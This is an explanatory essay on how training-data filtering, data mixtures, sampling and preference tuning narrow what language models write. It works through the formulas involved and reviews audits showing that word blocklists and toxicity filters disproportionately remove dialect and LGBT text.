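# How Training Data Composition Narrows What AI Models Produce

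## How training text becomes model output

A large language model is a program that writes text a word or part of a word at a time. It learns from a very large collection of text, and image generators learn in a similar way from captioned pictures. Developers discard most of what they can collect, decide how much of each remaining kind to use, and later add examples of the behaviour they want. Those choices affect both what a model can write and what it tends to write. Users who find chatbots bland often blame these choices, saying the models learned from safe-for-work corporate text.

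A chatbot asked for a crude joke to send to an old friend can fail in four ways. It may not know the slang or innuendo well enough to use it correctly. It may know the material but still write in the style of an office newsletter. It may write a decent joke but give the same one to many other people who ask. Or it may refuse. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (Jentzsch and Kersting, 2023) documented an early and well-known case of repetition, in which ChatGPT kept returning the same few jokes when asked again and again.

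These problems can arise at different stages of building a model, even though they look like one problem to a user. It therefore helps to know what happens at each stage.

### From web crawl to corpus

The training data for most open models starts with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages run by a nonprofit of the same name. Developers clean this text and add other sources, such as code and academic papers, to form the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which a model first learns to predict the next word or word piece. Commercial developers mostly keep their corpora private. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) say in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that the details of how closed models are trained are unknown.

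Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, has one of the few fully documented pipelines. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the data and code for every stage in *Olmo 3* (2025). They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots and first applied a blocklist, a list of words or web addresses used to decide which pages to remove. Theirs listed the addresses of spam and adult sites. For an earlier corpus called C4, Google engineers filtered by words instead, removing any page that contained at least one of more than 400 listed words. According to Orr's *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (2023), the words came from a list that engineers at the stock-photo company Shutterstock had written to clean up search suggestions. One of C4's creators told Orr that the team did not want to impose its own idea of good web content, and that Google would not have let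 it publish its own list anyway.

Next, the Olmo 3 team removed pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and used a language classifier to keep only the English ones. This left 38.8 billion documents. The team then deleted exact copies, near-copies and long passages that recur across pages, so that a page copied by a thousand sites counted about once. This brought the total down to 9.7 billion.

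A quality filter is a rule or classifier that keeps text resembling a chosen example of good writing or useful content. Someone has to choose that example, and Jurafsky and Martin call quality subjective. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a recent Chinese-English model whose developers score every web document on criteria including factual accuracy, information density, grammatical correctness and safety. A group chat between friends would presumably score low on most of these. Many developers also run a toxicity classifier, a small model that scores text for insults, hate, threats or sexual content, and discard text that scores too high.

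The order of these steps varies. *CuraWeb* (2026) removed duplicates first and then applied a list of spam and adult web addresses, which filtered out about one document in eighteen.

After filtering, developers choose the data mixture, which is the share of the corpus that comes from each source, topic or format. In Olmo 3, web pages supply 76% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), academic PDFs nearly 14% and program code about 7%. Mathematical web pages and research papers account for almost all the rest, and Wikipedia supplies a very small share. To set the proportions within the web text, Ettinger and colleagues sorted it into 24 topics and 20 quality bands. They trained many tiny models on different blends, then chose the blend that they predicted would do best on a set of tests covering mathematics, code and question answering. That blend sharply increased the shares of science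 and software. The highest-scoring pages could appear up to seven times, and the lowest-scoring pages were left out. One of the 24 topics is "Adult Content", so developers can still use the mixture to raise or lower the share of adult pages that an address blocklist missed.

About 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final mixture, or one in eighty of those the team started with. A great many of the others were copies or were not in English, so the ratio alone is a poor measure of lost variety. The loss depends on whether the remaining documents differ in kind from those removed, particularly in register. A register is a variety of language tied to a situation, such as casual chat, a legal notice or an academic paper. *Register Always Matters* (2025) draws on a long line of linguistic research in which register is among the strongest predictors of how language varies. A filter can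 keep a subject while removing most of the registers in which people discuss it. For instance, it might remove banter about sex while keeping medical articles on the subject.

### Prediction and sampling

During pretraining, a model predicts the next token in a text trillions of times. For each prediction, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the penalty smaller. The penalty depends only on that probability, so the training objective doesn't directly reward wit or good taste.

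The product of this stage is a base model: a model after pretraining and before developers train it to act as an assistant. To measure how well it predicts a given kind of text, researchers use perplexity, where lower is better. For a text of n tokens to which the model assigns probability P,

perplexity = P^(−1/n).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten options each time. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so it is hard to compare the perplexities of two models that split text differently.

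A model that predicts text can also write it. In the textbook's example, the model reads "So long and thanks for" and has only four words to choose from. It gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. In a process called sampling, the software draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable words. The model first produces a raw score u for each word, and the software converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(u/τ). At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At τ = 0.1 "all" rises to 0.95, while "your" and "that" fall to almost zero. At τ = 10 the four words become nearly equally likely.

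At the lowest temperature, the model always picks the most likely token, and Jurafsky and Martin describe the resulting text as "generic and often quite repetitive". So a model can sound dull because of a setting that someone chose after training. Raising the temperature lets through more very unlikely words, which make the sentences strange.

### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text, so it does not reliably answer requests. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early model that was told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a similar instruction about the theory of gravity. The University of New Mexico's teaching page *How language models are trained* (2026) makes the same point by showing, side by side, how the base and assistant versions of a small modern model respond to the same message about feeling overwhelmed at work.

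Post-training refers to the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant, though in practice the boundary between it and earlier training is blurry. Before post-training, the Olmo 3 team ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens of text, much of it synthetic, including a dataset of Reddit material rewritten as question-and-answer flashcards. Such rewriting may well preserve the facts in a Reddit thread, but it probably loses the way people talk there.

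Supervised fine-tuning is post-training on example answers that the model learns to imitate. For the larger reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues assembled about 2.25 million examples. More than 70% of them are mathematics, science or code, and other language models wrote most of the answers. Roughly 86,000 deal with safety, and models learn to refuse partly from examples like these. A typical one pairs a request for someone's social security number with a polite explanation of why the assistant will not help.

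Preference tuning makes a model more likely to produce answers that people or another model prefer. Each training item holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and the model shifts towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. Jurafsky and Martin point out that fine-tuning on good examples cannot push a model away from bad answers, because it never shows the model what to avoid. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, no person compared the two answers. The chosen answer came from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker related model, on the reasoning that a model learns from a consistent gap in quality.

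A final round of reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass an automatic check or, in open-ended chat, answers that another model scores highly. This stage also involves small decisions about which data to keep. The team's collection of real chatbot conversations contained a lot of role-play, with one fictional character appearing 1,284 times, so the team limited each character to ten appearances for balance. The decision seems sensible, but it shows how a popular, informal use of chatbots can shrink in the training data without anyone intending to censor it.

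Deployed chatbots also receive a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the operator places before the user's messages. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long and included directions about tone.

### Telling the failures apart

A coverage gap is a subject or register that a model handles badly because its training data contained too little of it. A tester can check for one by making the request as easy as possible, for example by specifying the kind of joke, naming the slang, and pasting in a few examples. If the output is still wrong, and the base model does no better, missing text is the likely cause. Further evidence would be higher perplexity on real conversations of that kind than a model that uses the same tokens but trained on more such conversations. The usual remedy is further training on the missing material, which Jurafsky and Martin describe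 for legal and medical language.

Default style is the register a model uses when the prompt doesn't specify one. Adding a sentence to the prompt can show whether a poor response comes from the default style or from missing knowledge. If adding "write it the way you'd text a mate" turns a newsletter-style response into a passable crude joke, the model already had the knowledge and only its default style was the problem. In a commercial chatbot, the system prompt may account for some of that default, and an outsider often cannot tell how much.

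Output diversity is how much a model's answers differ when it receives the same prompt repeatedly. Seeing it requires running the prompt many times and comparing the answers, which people who build products on these models learn quickly. In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), one of them recalled recruiting her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times. Diversity is also separate from style, since a model can write a hundred newsletters that are bland but all different, or tell every user the same filthy joke.

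The definition leaves out another kind of sameness, in which different models give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) distinguishes this from one model repeating itself. For example, a user who is tired of one chatbot's joke may switch to another chatbot and get the same joke.

Refusal is a trained decision not to answer. It should be treated separately from coverage gaps, default style and low diversity because developers add it on purpose. When a model refuses to tell a joke, researchers can't tell whether it could have told one. To find out, they need to test the base model or a version that was never trained on refusals. Sometimes a user asks for something crude and the model produces something clean without mentioning the change. This could be a gap, a default or a partial refusal. Researchers can't tell which from one transcript, but they often can by repeating the request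 in blunter terms.

### The corporate-text claim in three parts

The complaint about safe-for-work corporate text bundles together three statements, each of which could be true without the others:

1. Pretraining corpora consist mostly of corporate text.
2. Explicit text is missing from them.
3. These two facts cause the narrowness that users see.

Testing this claim requires a definition of "corporate". The natural one is text that companies publish for customers, investors or staff, such as product pages, press releases and help articles. Research papers are stiff but not corporate, so a corpus full of them would not support the claim as people usually put it. "Missing" also needs a careful definition. Blocklists of web addresses remove whole sites but let stray explicit passages through, so it is more realistic to ask how much explicit text developers have removed, and which kinds.

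The causal statement is the hardest to establish. Even if both statements about corpora are true, the narrowness could still come from fine-tuning on answers that other models wrote, from preference pairs, from the system prompt or from a low temperature.

Different kinds of evidence can test different parts of this account. Theory can show what must follow if a filter removes a given share of some kind of text, but not whether real corpora and models meet its assumptions. Dataset audits measure what a corpus contains and what a filter removed, so they are the right tool for testing the two statements about corpora. They don't include any measurements of models, and they mostly cover open corpora, so any conclusion about the best-known commercial systems is an extrapolation.

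Controlled training experiments come closest to isolating a cause. Researchers train models that differ only in their data and then compare them. *Register Always Matters*, for example, trained a series of small models, each on web text from a single register. Few groups can afford to do this with large models, and an effect found in a small model may be weaker or stronger in a large one. Comparing a base model with its own later versions is cheaper and shows at which stage variety disappears, though several things usually change between stages.

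Observing deployed chatbots shows what users actually get, but it doesn't separate the causes. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) raises this objection to studies that blame training for repetitive answers. A simple change in a prompt's wording also changes the measured diversity, so repetitive answers alone do not show that training is at fault. The paper leaves open whether the usual automatic measures of diversity track anything people would value as creativity. Assessing that requires human judges, who can tell whether a joke is funny or prose is dull, but not which stage of the pipeline caused the problem.

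## What theory predicts about filtered and rare text

A filter that removes most explicit pages from the training data can affect both what a model writes by default and what it can write when asked. Simple arithmetic can separate these two effects, and experiments on rare facts give a rough idea of how much text is enough for a model to learn from.

### How a filter changes the mixture

Suppose each document in a crawl belongs to one domain, such as news, recipes or explicit fiction. Let w_d be the share of the crawl that comes from domain d, and let p_d(x) be the probability of drawing the text x from that domain. The probability of drawing x from the whole crawl is a weighted sum:

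p(x) = Σ_d w_d p_d(x)

Now suppose a filter keeps a share k_d of each domain. The part of domain d that survives makes up w_d k_d of the original crawl, and everything that survives makes up Σ_j w_j k_j. Dividing the first by the second gives the domain's new share:

w′_d = w_d k_d / Σ_j w_j k_j

For example, say explicit text is 1% of a crawl, and the filter keeps 10% of it and 90% of everything else. The surviving explicit text is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the original crawl, and the other surviving text is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. Explicit text is now 0.001/0.892, or about 0.11%, of the filtered data. If the filter had kept 10% of everything, explicit text would still be 1%.

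The formula also implies that removing explicit pages can't, by itself, make a model's recipes or clean jokes more alike. In the example, every non-explicit text becomes more common by the same factor, so a recipe that was twice as common as another is still twice as common.

All this assumes that the filter keeps a random sample of each domain, which real filters don't do. Suppose the explicit 1% consists of 0.2% clinical writing and 0.8% erotica and banter. A filter that kept 45% of the clinical writing and 1.25% of the rest would still keep 10% of explicit text overall, but the share of erotica and banter would fall about seventyfold, from 0.8% to 0.011%.

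Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, tested how much of a quality filter's effect comes from changing the mix of topics and formats. They sorted web text into 24 topics and 24 formats, measured how two popular filters changed the shares, and trained models on text with the same shares but without the filters' choice of individual pages. For FineWeb-Edu, which favors educational pages, matching the shares alone gave up to 84% of the filter's improvement on standard tests. For the other filter, DCLM-fasttext, matching the shares did considerably worse, which means that much of its effect must come from the pages it picks within each topic and format. The tests were mostly question answering, so they don't measure how much stylistic variety survived.

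### Why a small share need not mean poor ability

A model that has learned the mixture well does not write explicit text 0.11% of the time whatever the prompt. The prompt is evidence about which domain the text belongs to. By Bayes' rule, the probability of domain d after a prompt c is

w′_d p_d(c) / Σ_j w′_j p_j(c)

If a blunt prompt's wording is 10,000 times as likely in explicit text as elsewhere, the probability that explicit text follows is about 99% before filtering and still about 92% after. For a neutral prompt, equally likely in every domain, the probability drops from 1% to 0.11%. The drop in percentage points is largest, from about 50% to 10%, for a prompt that only hints at something explicit, with wording 100 times as likely in explicit text as elsewhere. So the filter should make a base model miss innuendo more often by default, while barely changing its default response to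 a blunt request.

The calculation assumes that the model has still learned what explicit text looks like, which depends on the number of examples in the training data and not directly on their share. If the original crawl had a trillion tokens, the filter in the example would leave a billion tokens of explicit text, about as much as several thousand novels. That is probably plenty for learning the common vocabulary and plots, but it may be far too little for learning a particular subculture's slang, which might appear in only a handful of documents.

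### How ability grows with frequency

The best evidence on this comes from facts, because researchers can count how often they appear in training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took questions from two quiz datasets and counted the training documents that might have taught a model each answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough. When they checked 300 of the counted documents by hand, about 60% contained at least some relevant information.

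They then tested BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). On one of the two datasets, it answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions about rare things, which suggests that those questions aren't simply harder.

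Kandpal and colleagues also tested the cause directly by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, and training it again. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those with few, because the first model could hardly answer them either. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for fewer steps and was slightly worse overall, but that can't easily explain why the drop in accuracy depended on the number of relevant documents.

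BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 points as the number of documents grew a thousandfold, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase. If explicit or informal material behaves like quiz facts, filtering out 90% of it would lower accuracy by about 10 points on average.

Collecting more web text may not fix the rarest cases. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each question in five corpora and found that the counts were highly correlated between corpora (0.87 to 0.97). A subject that is rare in one corpus is usually rare in the others, so different companies' models may well share the same gaps. Accuracy on rare facts improved only slowly with model size. The paper estimates in one place that doing well on them would take a quadrillion parameters, and in another more than a quintillion, but both figures extrapolate very far from one family of models. Pasting the relevant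 Wikipedia passage into the prompt worked much better. This supports testing for a coverage gap by supplying the missing slang or examples. If the model then succeeds, it lacked information rather than general skill.

Image models show a similar pattern. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five sets of captioned images and tested 34 models on them, 10 that match images to text and 24 that generate images. Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time a concept's frequency was multiplied by the same factor. The pattern remained when they removed 50 million training images that closely resembled the test images, and it also appeared in models trained only on synthetic images and captions.

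They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Models that match images to text scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Some of the gap may reflect difficulty rather than rarity, since telling one kingbird from another is harder than recognizing a dog. For image generators, the main measure was an automatic score of how attractive the pictures looked, which is a weak test of whether they showed the right thing.

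### Thresholds

A gradual change in an average can hide sudden changes. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies for up to millions of people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed these into ordinary web text and trained models on the mixture. The details were random, so a model could only get them right by memorizing them.

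A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of the training text, but got 80% of the details right when they made up 40%. A smaller model, trained on fewer biographies, learned almost nothing until their share passed roughly 30%. Longer training barely helped. With the share fixed at 20%, the smaller model still scored close to zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

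Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A model has limited room, and training fills it with whatever reduces the prediction penalty most. Suppose a fact appears with frequency f in the corpus. Storing one bit of it saves a penalty proportional to f. Using the same room to predict other web text better also saves something, but less and less as the model grows. If the penalty on web text falls with model size M in proportion to M^(−α), then the saving from one more unit of room is proportional to M^(−α−1). The fact is worth storing only if f is above that level, so the threshold is

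f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

In their experiments, the measured exponent was 1.152, against a prediction of 1.283. A model ten times as large can therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer under the measured exponent, or about 19 times rarer under the predicted one. In the filtering example, where explicit text lost eight ninths of its share, a model would need to be about six times as large to learn the same explicit facts.

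The same paper also tested real models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on 14,000 questions. It used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each fact appeared in the training data, because nobody outside the companies could count this directly. As predicted, the popularity a fact needed for a model to know it reliably generally fell as models got larger, though the rate differed between families.

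The 30% threshold depends on how often each fact appears, so it doesn't carry over directly to text with a share of 0.11%. The biographies needed a large share because there were 1.28 million of them, and each made up only a tiny part of the training data. When Gu and colleagues kept a random 56% of the biographies without changing their overall share, each one appeared more often, and accuracy rose from nearly zero to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was still nearly zero. A model can therefore learn little from a corpus with a lot of text about unusual subjects if each subject comes up too rarely.

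Rewriting facts in a compact form also helped, because the same number of tokens could repeat each fact more often. On real Wikipedia biographies, this increased the number of facts learned by up to 20 times. This result suggests a good reason to turn Reddit threads into flashcards, as the Olmo 3 team did.

These sharp thresholds are compatible with the gradual curve that Kandpal and colleagues found. Facts differ in how hard they are to learn, so an average over thousands of them should rise smoothly even if a model learns each one suddenly. Gu and colleagues likewise expect thresholds to be less visible in mixed real-world data.

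It is less clear how far this applies to registers, because the theory assumes that the rare domain shares no information with the rest of the corpus. That is nearly true of random birthdays, but casual chat shares most of its grammar and vocabulary with other English. I therefore expect the theory to work best for arbitrary details, such as what a slang word means or which act a euphemism refers to, and to overestimate the damage to tone.

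### What preference tuning does to probabilities

Preference tuning takes a model already trained on a corpus and changes how likely it is to give each answer. Let x now be a whole answer to a fixed prompt, p_ref(x) the probability that the original model gives it, and r(x) its reward, a score for how much raters like it. If training maximized only the average reward, the optimal model would always give the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

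The common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then tries to maximize

Σ_x p(x) r(x) − β Σ_x p(x) log[p(x)/p_ref(x)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best p. It adds a term λ(Σ_x p(x) − 1), which makes the probabilities add up to one, and sets the derivative for each p(x) to zero:

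r(x) − β(log[p(x)/p_ref(x)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for p(x) gives

p*(x) ∝ p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this same formula to derive a method that trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

Preference tuning works much like a filter. A filter multiplies each domain's share by k_d, and preference tuning multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r(x)/β). The filter in the example made explicit text nine times rarer relative to everything else. Preference tuning does the same if explicit answers score 2.2β lower than others, because the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. With β at 0.1, that is a reward difference of only 0.22. A mild distaste among raters could therefore suppress a register as much as deleting most of it from the corpus. But the model has already learned the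 register before preference tuning, so the formula predicts a change in default style, not a coverage gap.

The formula leaves the relative probabilities of two answers unchanged if their rewards are equal. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for a simplified setting with several equally correct answers. So the penalty can preserve the original model's variety among equally good answers, but it can't add any.

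When rewards differ, even small gaps become exponential differences in probability, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Training that works as intended can therefore make outputs more alike. If two jokes start out equally likely and one scores half a point higher, the better joke becomes 1.6 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 148 times as likely at β = 0.1.

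### When raters prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a further cause of sameness, which is that raters like familiar text, and they find signs of this taste in real ratings. Their model uses the original model's own probabilities as a stand-in for familiarity. In the simplest case, where familiarity is all that separates the answers,

r(x) = α log p_ref(x)

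where α is the strength of the taste. Substituting this into the previous formula gives

p*(x) ∝ p_ref(x) exp((α/β) log p_ref(x)) = p_ref(x)^(1+α/β)

Suppose a model has three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. The chance that two users get the same joke rises from 46% to 65%. With a power of 4, the first joke would appear 94% of the time.

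For these three jokes, the effect is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/2. The two can differ in longer text, because temperature normally acts on one token at a time, while the formula acts on whole answers.

This kind of sharpening neither adds nor removes knowledge, so it would make outputs more alike without creating a coverage gap. It favors whatever the original model was already most likely to write, which for some prompts could be slang, so it doesn't by itself explain a default to corporate prose. That default needs another cause, such as a corpus or a set of example answers in which the style is already the most common, or raters who like it for its own sake.

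The formula for r also simplifies how raters judge answers. A model's probabilities are a poor guide to what people find familiar if a filter has removed things that people know well, like dirty jokes. The probability of a whole answer also falls with its length, so taken literally, the formula implies that raters prefer short answers. If raters value originality, that part of the reward can offset their preference for familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* accounts for this with a separate term for an answer's real usefulness, and the simple power law holds only among answers that are equal on that term.

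### Where the tuning formula can fail

The formula describes the best possible outcome for a given reward and penalty. Actual training may not reach it, but experiments support its general prediction about the penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that variety keeps falling during training without a KL penalty, and that adding one preserves some variety but lowers accuracy on the training problems.

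A strong penalty keeps a model close to where it started, so it is useful only if the model was already good at the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried six penalty strengths on a small model. On a task called PantryPlan, the original model scored 0.91 for diversity. After training with the strongest penalty, it scored 0.93 and found a correct answer within eight attempts on about 83% of problems. On a mathematical task, the same penalty held the success rate to 21%, while a method that reused correct solutions from earlier in training reached 82%.

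*Direct Preference Optimization* explains that the starting point, p_ref, normally comes from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning rather than from the base model. Any variety lost during fine-tuning is therefore missing from p_ref, and the penalty helps keep it missing.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, describe how that earlier loss could happen. They split writing into choosing what to say, z, and choosing how to say it:

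P(y) = ∫ R(z) Q(y|z) dz

Here y is the text, R(z) is the distribution of topics, intents and plots, and Q(y|z) is the distribution of wordings for each. Developers want fine-tuning to change Q, so that the model answers helpfully. But a model that imitates example answers also learns their R. If the example stories are nearly all about plucky children in small villages, the model will learn to tell that story, even though its corpus contained thousands of others. In the experiments, models that matched the fine-tuning data more closely wrote less varied stories, which is consistent with this account.

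Fine-tuning does not have to narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that output can be either less or more varied than the data it is meant to match, and that fine-tuning can bring it closer to the right level in both cases. On this account, the variety of the example answers matters more than whether a model is fine-tuned.

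## Audits of filters for sexual and toxic text

Researchers who have both a filter and the unfiltered text can measure what share of each kind of text the filter keeps, and so work out how it changes the corpus. Their audits cover the three common tools for removing sexual and toxic pages: word blocklists, web address blocklists and toxicity classifiers.

### How the filters decide

C4's blocklist filter removes a whole page if it contains any listed word, regardless of context. It would remove a page with the sentence "The clinic offers free advice on safe sex", because "sex" is on the list, but could keep a page with "Those people are vermin and we should drive them out", which contains no listed word.

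Software that uses an address blocklist rejects pages by their web address alone, before reading them. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million websites, used with a score for suspicious words in the address. The developers found that widely used lists wrongly included popular blogging platforms and pop-culture sites. Blocking a blogging platform removes much informal writing along with any pornography it hosts. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) points out that address lists also let through abusive posts on ordinary sites.

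A toxicity classifier scores each text, and developers remove those that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more abuse but also more harmless text. Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, was trained on forum comments that people had rated for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Perspective is far more accurate than rules such as word lists, but it mislabels some neutral text and reflects its raters' values.

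### What C4's word list removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues published the founding audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, in 2021. They built a second version of C4 using every filter except the word list, so the two versions differ only in what the list removed. The version without the list has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, while C4 has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The list therefore removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens.

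These figures imply that removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for pages that stayed. A longer page has more chances to contain a listed word, so a long story or forum thread is more likely to be removed than a short product description, even if its language is no cruder on average.

Dodge and colleagues then sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, health, law and politics. The remaining 69% of pages were not necessarily harmless, since a page about politics can be hateful or obscene. The team also read a small sample of removed pages that mentioned lesbian or gay people. They judged 22% of the pages with the word "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sample was offensive or sexual, but the list also removed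 a lot of ordinary writing about gay life, including pages about same-sex marriage and dating. Of the 22 kinds of identity term the team checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be on a removed page.

To compare dialects, the team used an existing statistical model built from 60 million tweets and US census data. The list removed 42% of the pages the model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. A model built from tweets can label long web pages only roughly, but the gap is very large. A likely reason is that some listed words are ordinary or friendly in one community and insulting in another. Dodge and colleagues give the example of a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed.

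However, the word list explains only part of the scarcity of African American English in C4. The dialect made up 0.07% of pages after filtering, and undoing the 42% loss would raise that to only about 0.11%. Nearly all of the scarcity therefore predates the word list and may come from the crawl, the earlier filters or the way the dialect model classifies web pages.

The same audit offers some evidence about corporate text in C4. Google's patent archive contributed more text than any other website, and the top 25 also included Wikipedia, newspapers and open-access science publishers. Most of this text is formal, but little of it is the kind that companies write for customers or staff. That ranking doesn't cover the many smaller sites, where most company pages would be.

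### Comparing several filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on the same text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 release. Each sample contained, on average, about 128,000 mentions of people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database. They then checked how many of the sentences with these mentions each filter would remove.

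C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people with origins in postcolonial countries, it removed 3.0% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. Pornography accounts for part of the gap between women and men, since pornographic actor was the occupation that this list and the other toxicity filters removed most often among Western women. The test covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so its results may not apply to text about other people. It also removes single sentences, whereas C4's rule removes whole pages and would remove more.

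The second word list came from research on hate speech. Its five most frequent matches included "slave" and "blacks", but also "married to". The list and three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of mentions in every group. The classifiers often disagreed about which sentences to remove, so two developers who both "filter toxic text" may remove largely different text. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, while a classifier from the pipeline of the open corpus Dolma flagged 2,649. The third, profanity-check, flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier did.

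Two quality filters removed far more mentions, between 11% and 45%, but they were poor at finding toxic sentences. One, which favored pages that resemble Wikipedia, kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those the toxicity filters had flagged.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested filters on sentences that mention gender or region of origin, drawn from 102,727 Common Crawl pages. The filters were C4's word list, the hate-speech list, the Dolma classifier and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. They also tested three guardrails, models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use and block what they class as unsafe.

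C4's list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of transgender mentions and 48.5% of cisgender ones. It also flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men. The other three filters did not flag transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. The hate-speech list flagged 3.5% of transgender mentions and 5.7% of cisgender ones, the Dolma classifier flagged 20.5% and 23.0%, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. All three guardrails had gaps in the same direction as C4's list.

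The team calculated these high percentages on 72,659 sentences that it describes as flagged by at least one filter, so they do not mean that C4's list would remove three quarters of everything written about transgender people. Counting only flagged sentences can create a gap between groups even if the list treats them identically. Suppose the list flags 40 of every 1,000 sentences about each group. If other filters flag another 40 about cisgender people but only 10 more about transgender people, the list's share of the flagged sentences is 50% for cisgender people and 80% for transgender people. In the earlier benchmark, which used all mentions, the same list removed only a few percent.

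The published numbers also don't quite fit the description of the sample. If each sentence had been flagged by at least one of the four filters, the filters' rates for any group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to about 77%, so at least 23% of those sentences must have passed all four filters at the thresholds used for the published rates. The paper doesn't explain this. The direction of the gap is plausible, given what Dodge and colleagues found about sexual orientation, but its size is uncertain.

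The strangest result is for Central America, where C4's list flagged 99.3% of mentions and the guardrails Qwen3Guard and Llama-Guard flagged 98.7% and 95.9%. Llama-Guard's rate for other regions was 26.2%. Stranisci and colleagues interpret this as bias against the region but give no cause. A more likely explanation is repetition. A single escort or pornography site that lists nationalities on many pages could supply most of the sentences. The guardrails classify whole sentences rather than just matching words, so their agreement with the list suggests that the sentences were sexual. The Dolma classifier flagged only 8.1%, which is also consistent with sexual adverts, since they needn't be abusive. The team doesn't mention removing duplicate text, and its margins of error treat every sentence as independent. Counting the distinct pages that the sentences came from would test this explanation.

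The audit also asked two undergraduate linguistics students interning with the team which of 500 sentences they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it, but an annotator wanted to keep the sentence because it was useful health information.

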